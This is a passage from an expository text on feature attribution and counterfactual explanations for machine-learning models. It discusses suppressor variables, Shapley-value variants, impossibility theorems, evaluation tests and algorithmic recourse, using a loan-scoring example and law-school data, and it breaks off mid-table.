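The conditional Shapley values are 1/4 for $X_1$ and 3/4 for $X_2$. $X_2$ gets all its credit from the order in which $X_1$ is known first. Once $X_1$ is known to be low, a high $X_2$ accounts for that low value, and the expected output rises.

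Martin and Haufe illustrate the same effect with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their model, the average glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 is therefore typical both of a diabetic who has eaten nothing and of a healthy patient who has eaten 100 units. Given the reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so conditional Shapley values give it negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes.

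Their remedy, cc-Shapley, measures how much observing one feature changes the expected target after someone sets other features in the world. Setting a patient's glucose level would cut its links with diabetes and breakfast. Breakfast would then provide no information about diabetes, so its attribution is zero. The method requires a causal graph of the features and the target, and the attributions generally don't add up to the change in output. They also describe the target rather than a particular trained model.

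The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, an earlier causal variant, still give breakfast negative credit. Asymmetric Shapley values give it zero if breakfast must join before glucose. In the example with $X_1 = Y - X_2$, letting $X_2$ join first gives 0 to $X_2$ and +1 to $X_1$. This attribution is complete and consistent with the statistical association property, but choosing the order requires knowing that $X_2$ affects $X_1$ and not the reverse.

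### The charge against current methods and axioms

Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods which credit suppressors cannot reliably serve three common purposes, one of which is checking a model. A doctor who sees that age is important to the model may reject a sound diagnosis because age is unrelated to the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may use sex to correct another feature for differences between men and women that are irrelevant to job performance. An auditor who sees only the attribution can't distinguish this model from one that treats sex as evidence about performance.

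In scientific discovery, a gene highlighted by an attribution method may be unrelated to the disease. When a doctor uses attributions to choose an intervention, changing a highlighted feature may change the model's output but not the patient's health. Advice based on counterfactual explanations has the same weakness.

Haufe and colleagues also object that axioms such as sensitivity are "sanity checks" that don't define a correct explanation or show that it suits a purpose. Common tests of explanations don't do this either. A method scores better for highlighting $X_2$ on a test that deletes the highlighted features and measures the loss of accuracy, because the model does predict worse without it. They want researchers to start from what a user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it against known answers.

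Axioms can't determine which question a user asks, but they can help define a correct answer once the question is about the model. For the model $x_1 + x_2$ with a baseline of zero, completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) together allow only the attributions −1 and +2, which are the amounts by which the two entries move the output.

### The reply that the model does use the feature

Defenders of interventional attribution can reply that the model does use $X_2$. It adds $X_2$ to every prediction, and the predictions would be worse without it. A kitchen scale that subtracts the weight of the bowl uses the bowl's weight in the same way, although that weight is unrelated to the amount of flour in the bowl. The output is unrelated to $X_2$ across real cases because the model uses $X_2$ to cancel the noise.

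On this view, an attribution of zero would misdescribe the model. Suppose an engineer relies on that zero and lets the data feed for $X_2$ fail, so the program receives the average of 0 instead of 2. The output changes from 1 to −1. If she instead drops the column and retrains, the best prediction from $X_1$ alone leaves half of the target's variance unexplained (again with equal variances for $Y$ and $X_2$). She could have anticipated both problems from the attribution of +2.

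The mistake is to read an attribution that describes the model as if it described the world. Chen and colleagues call the first kind "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". The critics partly agree. Wilming, Budding and colleagues say that knowing which inputs influence a model may help with debugging, and Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to find and remove unused features.

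However, the reply doesn't explain why the model uses a feature. Suppose that in another dataset $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and the target is their sum. The best model is again $x_1 + x_2$, and the same input gets the same attributions of −1 and +2. In that dataset $X_2$ is real evidence about the target, whereas in the original example it only removes noise. Interventional attribution doesn't account for this difference in how the features and the target are related.

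### What each side's argument covers

The reply is convincing when someone needs to know what the program depends on, such as when debugging, deciding which data feeds to maintain, or checking compliance with a rule that bans an input. If a rule forbids a hiring model to use sex, the model breaks it even when it uses sex only to correct another feature. Deciding whether the rule should allow such a correction, however, requires knowing why the model uses sex.

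The critics have the stronger argument when someone wants to know whether a model has learned a false shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, and in a third there were no watermarks. Networks trained on the uneven version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similarly watermarked pictures but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals.

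Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, highlighted the watermark for all the networks, even those trained on pictures without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether watermarks had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to conspicuous structures in the picture.

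This comes partly from the importance measure, which ignored the sign of the attributions and so didn't record whether a watermark pushed the output towards "dog". The attribution methods also gave watermarks much less importance when bright pixels had small values instead of large ones. Still, a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a shortcut. Changing which pictures had watermarks and measuring accuracy did reveal the shortcut, and that too is an intervention on the inputs.

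Some defenders of interventional attribution agree with its critics when the goal is scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that the dummy axiom, their name for Sensitivity(b), is not necessarily useful in general, because a biologist cares about the process that produced the data rather than one fitted model. But the conditional Shapley values that did better in their gene experiment can also give credit to a suppressor.

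Reporting a feature's separate roles instead of a single number can show both that the feature helps a model and that it is uninformative by itself. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) does this for whole datasets by dividing a feature's contribution to predicting the target into what it contributes alone, through interactions, and through its dependence on other features. In the example with equal variances, $X_2$ explains none of the target's variance alone or through interactions, but adding it to $X_1$ explains a further half through dependence.

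Neither interventional attribution nor the statistical association property is enough for choosing a treatment. In the example, $X_1$ is related to the target and satisfies the property, but $Y$ affects $X_1$ and not the reverse, so changing $X_1$ would not change $Y$. Similarly, lowering a fever with a drug doesn't cure the infection that caused it.

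## What attributions let a user predict about the model

Users often can't tell from an attribution alone how the output would change if one input changed and the others stayed fixed, though even people who only want to know about the model may expect to. An applicant who sees −4 beside income wants to know whether entering a higher income would raise the score. An auditor who sees a zero beside sex wants to know whether changing that entry would leave the score unchanged.

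Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that computes $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ from a single input with mean 0 and variance 1. For someone with $x = 1$, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the attribution is +2. Raising $x$ would lower this person's output, because 2 is the model's maximum, but the positive attribution might lead them to expect an increase.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials, in which researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain rules had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. The paper proves that this kind of inference is not guaranteed to be correct in general.

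### Guessing between two kinds of behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. The user picks an input, a feature and a range around the feature's current value, and wants to choose between two hypotheses, such as that the model's output rises across this range or that it falls. To choose, the user applies a rule, which may be randomized, to the attribution.

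Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. (This statistical term has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom.) The theorem states that for any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and for any rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

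Flipping a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, and always answering "it rises" achieves 1 + 0. So no rule based on these attributions has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem covers integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values.

The result that attributions can fail to distinguish two model behaviours requires two conditions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user asks about, which is nearly always true. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include, for each behaviour, models that behave that way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't meet it, and most attribution methods do identify their behaviour.

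### Four models of one applicant

The idea of the proof fits in a small example. Fix savings at 2, so that the score depends only on income. The applicant's income is 3, the baseline is 5, and the applicant asks what happens between 2 and 4. Here are four possible models, with straight lines joining the outputs:

| Model | Output at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | at 5 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
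| A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | −4 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 6 | 12 | −4 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 | +4 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 3 minus the output at 5. Models A, B and C therefore get the same attribution, although a slightly higher income raises the score in A, lowers it in B and has no effect in C. Models A and D behave identically between 2 and 4, but their attributions have opposite signs.

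Any rule that uses only the attribution must answer "rises" with the same probability $p$ for A and B. It is therefore right with probability $p$ for A and $1 - p$ for B, and these add up to 1. When the baseline is a group of cases, one can change the function outside the range so that its average output gives the desired attribution. With several features, one can use a sum of one-feature functions, because linearity then makes each feature's attribution depend only on that feature's function.

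The plain gradient at an income of 3 is 2 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C, so it distinguishes all three. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to the input, the gradient always separates features that noticeably affect the output from those that barely do. The same gradient fails Sensitivity(a) because it does not reflect how the output changes further from the input.

The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that a user needs some reason to rule out models like B, not that attributions are useless for the models people actually train. Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken in describing the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

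Attributions can mislead for simple models too. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models such as $ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1, and the baseline distribution has a mean of 0 and a mean square between 1/2 and 1. If $a = 1$, the output increases with $x$ at $x = 1$, but the attribution is negative. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least 28% of these models.

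### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions do better in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. To find the right answers for a sample of test cases, they set one feature to 20 values within 10% of its range above or below its original value and ran the model on each.

The first task was to say whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would. The rule was to answer yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold. The second task was to use the size of the attribution to identify features that strongly affected the output. Correct detections were plotted against false alarms for 40 thresholds.

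SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients at nearby points) did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

The poor result in the first task is partly due to the rule used there. In the lender's linear model, an income of 3 has an attribution of −4 because it is below average, so the rule implies that raising income doesn't help. Dividing the attribution by the income's difference from the baseline, as described earlier, would give the right slope. The sign problem may also explain why integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average. No value is below the minimum, so in a linear model the attribution's sign then matches the slope. This objection doesn't affect the theorem, which also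 covers rules that use the input and the baseline.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then running the model to answer it. An applicant who asks whether an income of 4 would raise the score needs only one more run. In the experiments, finding the correct answers took 20 runs per feature and case, while the SHAP estimates for tabular data averaged over 100 reference cases and 500 sets of features.

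Some questions take many more runs. One can check that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range by trying random values in it. If the effect shows up in a share $q$ of the range, $n$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. A limit on the model's steepness keeps $q$ from being too small, because an output that changes noticeably at one point must also change at nearby points. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output can change no faster than its inputs, and ask whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels moves the output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would answer this with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

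These runs are also interventions on the inputs, so the theorem is an argument against compressing many runs into one number per feature, not against varying the inputs to learn about a model.

### Products and other interactions

One number per feature also hides interactions. Let a model multiply two independent features that both average 0, and let the input be (1, 6). If only one feature is known, the expected output is 0, because the other averages 0. The output of 6 appears only when both are known, so each feature gets 3. The model $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ gives the same output and the same attributions:

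| Model | Output at (1, 6) | Attributions | Effect of adding 1 to $x_1$ | Effect of adding 1 to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | 6 | 3 and 3 | +6 | +1 |
| $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 6 | 3 and 3 | +3 | +0.5 |

A user who sees only the attributions can't tell which model produced them, or that the output is six times as sensitive to the first feature as to the second. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example, $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, where each feature averages 0. At the input (1, 1, 1) each feature gets 1, although changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$. To solve this, *Shapley Sets* gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ a joint attribution.

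Kumar and colleagues prove that when a model is the product of $d$ independent features with mean 0, every feature has a Shapley value of $f(x)/d$, however large or small its own value is. They trace the problem to the additivity axiom, the counterpart of linearity for value functions. Without this axiom, other rules are possible, including one that splits the total equally among all features that contribute anything. That rule would be useless for a linear model because it ignores the coefficients. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for a product.

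An equal split is a poor guide to how the model's output will change when one of the features changes, though it may be a reasonable way to divide credit.

One remedy is to report interactions separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which give a table of each feature's main effect and the interaction between every pair of features. For the product above, both main effects are 0 and the interaction is 6. For the sum, the main effects are 3 and 3 and the interaction is 0, so a reader can tell the two models apart.

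Larger groups of features can interact too. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes *n*-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to $n$ features. If $n$ is the total number of features, they reproduce the value function exactly, but there may then be as many values as coalitions. Researchers disagree about how to define interactions. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several definitions and notes that the usual axioms determine a unique rule for individual features but not for interactions.

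### Rankings that change after retraining

A user may also want to know whether an attribution would still hold if the lender trained the model again. When features are strongly correlated, the ranking can change even if the new model is equally accurate. As an earlier section mentioned, Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can then have three desirable properties at once. Their theorem, the Attribution Impossibility, concerns rankings of features by their importance across a dataset, such as the average size of their SHAP values. The properties are:

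- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts a feature with a larger attribution above one with a smaller attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model gives the first a larger attribution and another gives the second a larger one. This is easy to satisfy if the two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping their roles in any model that gives the first a larger attribution produces an equally accurate model that gives the second a larger one.

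Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say income above debt ratio. Because it is stable, it does so for every model. But some model gives debt ratio the larger attribution, and a ranking faithful to that model must put debt ratio first, so no ranking can have all three properties.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Some of the project's 305 theorems depend on further assumptions about how particular models train, but the impossibility result needs only the Rashomon property. Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions.

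The theorem's practical importance depends on how often and how strongly equally good models disagree. For a pair of interchangeable features, Caraker and colleagues calculate that two training runs disagree half the time, and they measured 48% on a breast cancer dataset. How strongly they disagree depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, so the feature it happens to choose first takes most of the shared information. At a correlation of 0.9, their idealised formula predicts that the trees use this feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but the measured ratio was about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. In random forests, which train each tree independently, the ratio approaches 1 as trees are added.

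The proposed remedy, DASH, is the averaging over retrained models mentioned earlier. It makes the ranking more stable but no longer complete, since interchangeable features tie. It needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the gap between two features' average attributions and $\sigma$ is how much the difference between their attributions varies across training runs. The lender still uses its original model for decisions.

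DASH suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for this kind of model and data. It is less suitable for explaining a refusal, because the refusal came from one particular model.

### Testing attributions by changing inputs

Researchers often test attributions by changing the inputs. A deletion test, like the one on photographs described earlier, removes the features with the largest attributions first. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order. If the output falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, the attribution scores well on faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relies on.

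Such tests can be circular, because the choice of test points can determine in advance which method scores best. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that use the attributions to predict the model's outputs at artificial points near the input and then measure the squared error. If the points come from random noise around the input, the method that minimises this error is LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the points are mixtures of the input and the average case, with suitable weights, the method is SHAP.

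*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the more general point that one can define an explanation as whatever scores best on any given test, or invent a test on which any given explanation method scores best. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) takes the first approach, with a method that optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, the same curves it uses to measure faithfulness. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) notes that the tests have at least three settings that a researcher must choose, and shows how to exploit this freedom to manipulate the results.

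Optimising the score on a test makes sense when the test measures what the user wants to know. Someone who needs to know which few pixels to hide to change a classification should search for those pixels. But a high score obtained this way doesn't show that the method answers other questions well.

### Networks with known answers

One solution is to build a model whose workings are known. Designing the data isn't enough. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter, but the network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

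A network with weights set by hand counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and reports the most common of those colours. Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally and the background doesn't matter, so the correct attributions are known.

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed with the usual black baseline. LIME's result depended on how the software first divided the image into regions.

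Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the tests themselves. They ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the known answers and compared this ranking with the one from each test. In one version, the network ignored unfamiliar colours. In the other, it responded to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly:

| Test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unpredictable response |
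|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the model responded unpredictably to off-distribution inputs, the insertion test's ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one. Such inputs can therefore distort the tests as well as the attributions.

A method that fails on this network can't be reliable for all networks, but Zhang and colleagues stress that passing doesn't prove a method will work elsewhere. The known answers treat the background colour as the absence of a feature, whereas a black baseline treats black as the absence. The failure with a black baseline therefore comes partly from this mismatch, not from an error in calculating the attributions.

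### The AXE framework

Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that avoids both artificial inputs and known answers. It starts from the idea that a good explanation names features that help a user predict the model's output. For each case, AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest attributions and finds the real cases most similar to it on those features alone. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict the model's output for the original case. The score is the share of cases it predicts correctly.

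Rawal and colleagues tried it on ten models built to mislead users of SHAP and LIME, trained on one credit dataset and two crime datasets. The models, produced with an earlier attack, use sex or race to make predictions about real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME uses, so that a harmless feature appears most important. The researchers wrote explanations that named the protected feature and others that named a harmless one, and checked which kind each test rated better.

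AXE scored the honest explanations higher than the false ones for all ten models, with honest scores of at least 0.955 and false scores of at most 0.765. A test that changes the features labeled important in an explanation failed for three of the ten models, and one that changes the features labeled unimportant failed for seven.

This is good evidence that AXE can expose this attack. But a feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. If a model returns the first of two features that are always equal, an explanation that names only the second gets a perfect score, because neighbours on the second feature have the same output. AXE therefore rewards explanations that credit an unused feature, much as conditional Shapley values do. It also ignores the signs of the attributions, so it can't show whether a user would correctly predict the direction of a change.

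### What an attribution does reveal

Two inferences from earlier sections hold for any model. A non-zero interventional attribution means that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs, unless it comes from sampling error. If the input and a single baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's attribution equals the whole difference between their outputs.

A zero attribution lets a user predict much less about the model. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model of two features whose data lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring depends on the first feature, but that feature's interventional attribution is zero at every point there, because the outputs away from the ring are chosen to make the averages cancel. An analyst therefore can't safely drop a feature just because its attributions are zero throughout the data.

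Attributions let a user predict more when the user knows that the model has a simple form. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, replacing a feature with random draws from the baseline subtracts exactly that feature's attribution from the average output. If the model is also linear, the user can recover the feature's coefficient and use it to predict the effect of any change to that feature.

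In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalise this. They start with the set of models that a user considers possible. Learning the prediction for one input rules out some of these models, and an explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the number of prediction patterns that the remaining models allow on a random sample of other inputs.

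Interventional SHAP is not informative in this sense if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can give almost any outputs on the sample, because its outputs on other inputs can be adjusted to keep the attributions the same. SHAP becomes informative when the tree's depth is limited enough. For example, a tree with a single split uses only one feature, so if income has a non-zero attribution, changing any other feature would leave every applicant's score unchanged.

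Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. Gradients are uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function, but informative if its steepness and curvature are low enough. The negative results also hold when the user receives explanations for any finite number of cases. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing facts about the model's stability alongside its explanations. A lender could, for instance, tell applicants that its score never falls as income rises, which would rule out model B.

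## Counterfactual explanations and the objections to them

A refused applicant may care less about how the score came about than about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input for which the model's decision would have been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand automated decisions that affect them, contest those decisions, and learn what to change to get a better result next time.

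They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model gave the score $p$ because certain features had certain values, and that the score would have been $p'$ if those features had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the changes are as small as possible.

The lender's score is 2 × income + savings, and the pass mark is 10. The applicant with income 3 and savings 2 scores 8. Adding 1 to income would raise the score to 10. So would adding 2 to savings, or adding 0.8 to income and 0.4 to savings.

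### Searching for the nearest case

Training a model means adjusting its weights to fit the data. Wachter and colleagues leave the weights alone and adjust the input instead:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed one and $y'$ the desired output. The first term penalises outputs that differ from $y'$, and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from $x$. The software solves the problem for a small $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves it again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

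Suppose $d$ adds up the changes in income and savings. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise adds 0.875 to income and reaches a score of 9.75, which is still a refusal. With $\lambda = 10$, the score is 9.975, and as $\lambda$ grows, the increase in income approaches the full 1.

A different distance gives a different answer. As a sensible default, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of applicants from the median:

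$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

If the MAD is 1 for income and 4 for savings, each of the three changes is the nearest by one measure:

| Change | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Sum divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Savings +2 | 2 | 2 | **0.5** |
| Income +0.8, savings +0.4 | 1.2 | **0.89** | 0.9 |

Straight-line distance favours small changes to many features. The two sums favour changing few features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

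The same thing happened when Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student, recorded as black, had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0. The network predicted −0.77 for this student, where 0 is the average. Wachter and colleagues asked what would raise the prediction to 0.

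| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Changes divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The unscaled distance counts a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point, although grades vary over a much narrower range, so the search returns a grade average that no student could have. Wachter and colleagues had to restrict race to its two recorded values for these results. Without the restriction, the unscaled search gave this student a race of −0.3.

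### Savings that already count in the applicant's favour

Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant's attributions were −4 for income and +1 for savings. The savings attribution is positive because this applicant has saved more than average. Saving more can still be a route to approval, because a counterfactual is the smallest change from the applicant's current values that would put them over the pass mark.

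The principal reasons that US lenders must give are closer to an attribution than to a counterfactual. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the official methods for choosing these reasons ignore the pass mark and tend to find extreme deficiencies, whereas a counterfactual tends to find near misses. Applicants told only to "save 2 more" get useful advice but don't learn that their income lost them 4 points. If they are given only the principal reasons, they may not learn what to do, because the rules let a lender write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

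### Who picks the counterfactual

Someone has to choose among the many changes that would reverse a decision, because the data don't determine which to use. Dividing by the MAD makes a change in savings count as small if savings vary widely among applicants, but this applicant may still find it much harder to save 2 than to earn 1.

Barocas and colleagues object that the choice gives the decision maker a great deal of power. A lender at best decides what is good for the applicant and at worst serves its own interests. For example, a lender that also sells savings accounts could steer people towards saving. To learn what an applicant would prefer, the lender would have to collect more personal information, which would reduce the applicant's privacy.

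Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which also makes it harder to hide an inconvenient one. Their search can find different counterfactuals when it starts from different random inputs. Barocas and colleagues reply that enough counterfactuals will reveal the model. In the loan example, two are enough. An applicant who knows that the score is a weighted sum, and learns that raising income by 1 or savings by 2 would be enough to pass, can work out that income counts twice as much as savings, and from that work out who passes. This benefits the applicant, but a lender that regards its formula as a trade secret will want to disclose less. A few counterfactuals would reveal far less about a large network.

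### One changed case without a rule

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that a counterfactual does not explain a decision unless a general equation comes with it. Their example is Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate whose loan application is rejected at an income of \$32,000 and would be approved at \$35,000. The model might ignore his income until it reaches \$35,000, or it might accept \$34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual would be the same either way, and it shows neither the relative importance of the features nor how they interact. They add that no physicist would offer a list of such cases in place of the governing equation.

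Wachter and colleagues adapted their idea of counterfactual explanation from the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition on knowledge, that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. (Philosophers call this condition "sensitivity", but it is unrelated to the axiom.) White and d'Avila Garcez question this origin, because they find no argument for why a condition on knowledge should also define an explanation. They prefer Woodward's account, which requires a generalisation as well as a what-if case.

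Their own method, CLEAR, supplies both. It creates artificial cases near the input, runs the model on them, fits an equation to the results and reports how much the equation's predictions differ from the model's. In one example, a network trained on census data gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than \$50,000. Changing the person's marital status to "married" raised this to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61.

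The objection is hard to answer if the goal is to understand a model. The loan formula gives every counterfactual for every applicant, and it can't be recovered from any single one of them. But a fitted equation is only approximately right, and White and d'Avila Garcez accept that it may be too complex for a bank customer. The statement that an income of 4 would have been enough is exactly right for this applicant, and she can check it against the pass mark without any mathematics.

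### Some of the causes, but not all

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, thinks that counterfactual explanations provide partial causal understanding of a model's output but don't reliably provide full causal understanding. Partial understanding means correctly identifying at least one cause, while full understanding means identifying all the causes and nothing else.

A counterfactual explanation can leave out causes. In the loan example, "With an income of 4 you would have passed" correctly identifies income as a cause of the refusal. But savings of 4 would also have reversed the decision, so low savings were a cause too, and someone told only about income won't know this.

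A counterfactual explanation can also err by naming a feature that played no part, but an exact search for the nearest counterfactual avoids this. Suppose the nearest counterfactual changes both income and shoe size. Resetting shoe size to its original value would give an even nearer case, which therefore cannot reverse the decision. Shoe size must then affect the model's output. But if the search stops before it finds the nearest counterfactual, the result may include changes that do nothing. An analyst can detect these by resetting the changed features one at a time and running the model again.

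Baron warns against settling for explanations that merely satisfy people. An explanation can feel convincing because it is familiar or offers a clear plan, without giving the listener true beliefs about causes. He suggests combining counterfactuals with the methods Pearl and Woodward developed for identifying causes. Giving several counterfactuals is an easier step in the same direction. In the loan example, two counterfactuals together name both causes.

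### Advice that fails in life

The definition keeps all other features constant, but people can rarely do so. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant told that a higher income would be enough might take a better-paid job, but this resets the length of employment, so the lender may refuse again. If the applicant instead waits for a raise, the length of employment also grows, so a smaller raise than the one in the explanation could be enough.

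In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) raise a central objection to using counterfactuals as a guide to recourse, which means acting to reverse an unfavourable decision. As White and d'Avila Garcez summarise the argument, the nearest changed input is often a poor or even impossible goal, because changing one feature changes others that depend on it. On this argument, one should instead search for the least demanding set of actions, using a causal model of the person's circumstances to predict their effects.

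In the earlier example, where people save half of any extra income, each unit of a pay rise adds 2.5 points. The applicant therefore needs a rise of only 0.8 to gain the missing 2 points, compared with 1 in the ordinary counterfactual. This single action produces the third change in the list above, income +0.8 and savings +0.4.

Someone must supply the causal model, though, and the true one is rarely known. Wachter and colleagues consider this requirement impractical for a lay audience. They also defend the assumption that features vary separately when the counterfactual is used to check for errors in the data rather than to give advice. If a counterfactual shows that an income of 4 would have been enough, the applicant can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly. A clerk's typing error changes only one entry, so the assumption fits this use well.

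Barocas and colleagues list further assumptions behind the advice:

- The model stays the same while the applicant acts on the advice. Raising income by \$5,000 may take six months of hard work, by which time waiting might have been enough.
- Larger changes in the recommended direction also work. An applicant who needs an income of 4 will expect 5 to be enough, but a complex model might refuse at 5.
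- The change does no harm elsewhere in the applicant's life, such as in other people's decisions about her.

When a model may change, one remedy is to look for a counterfactual that works for every plausible version of it. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write this as the same search with the condition that all the models in a chosen set give the desired output. If retraining might lower the weight on income from 2 to as low as 1.8, an applicant with savings of 2 needs an income of 8/1.8, or about 4.44. Such advice is safer but sets a higher target than the present model requires.

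### Changing the entry for race

The law student's counterfactuals all changed the student's race, so nobody could follow them as advice. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart have raised a more basic objection, that it may not be possible to vary social categories such as race and gender while holding the rest of a person fixed. A person's race affects where they grow up, how others treat them and which schools they attend. If they are right, it is unclear who the white version of this student, with the same grades and exam score, would be.

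This objection is serious for any claim about the student but weaker for a claim about the network, which receives race as a 0 or a 1. Changing the 1 to a 0 and running the network again is a well-defined experiment, whatever race turns out to be.

The experiment can reveal unequal treatment. By the resetting argument, if a nearest counterfactual changes race, the prediction depends on the entry for race. The original predictions also suggest this, since another student, recorded as white, had a better prediction than the black student (−0.57 instead of −0.77) despite a lower grade average (2.7) and a much lower exam score (18.3).

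Wachter and colleagues stress that although a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depends on race, one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of changing the result. The counterfactuals for the white students never changed race, although the same network used race for them too. Dependence on race also doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since the law may allow a justification. They recommend looking for systematic bias through statistical analysis of many decisions rather than explanations of single ones.

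### Properties that no explanation method can combine

The axioms for attribution have recently gained a counterpart. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine axioms for methods that explain a classifier's decisions by listing feature values:

| Axiom | Requirement |
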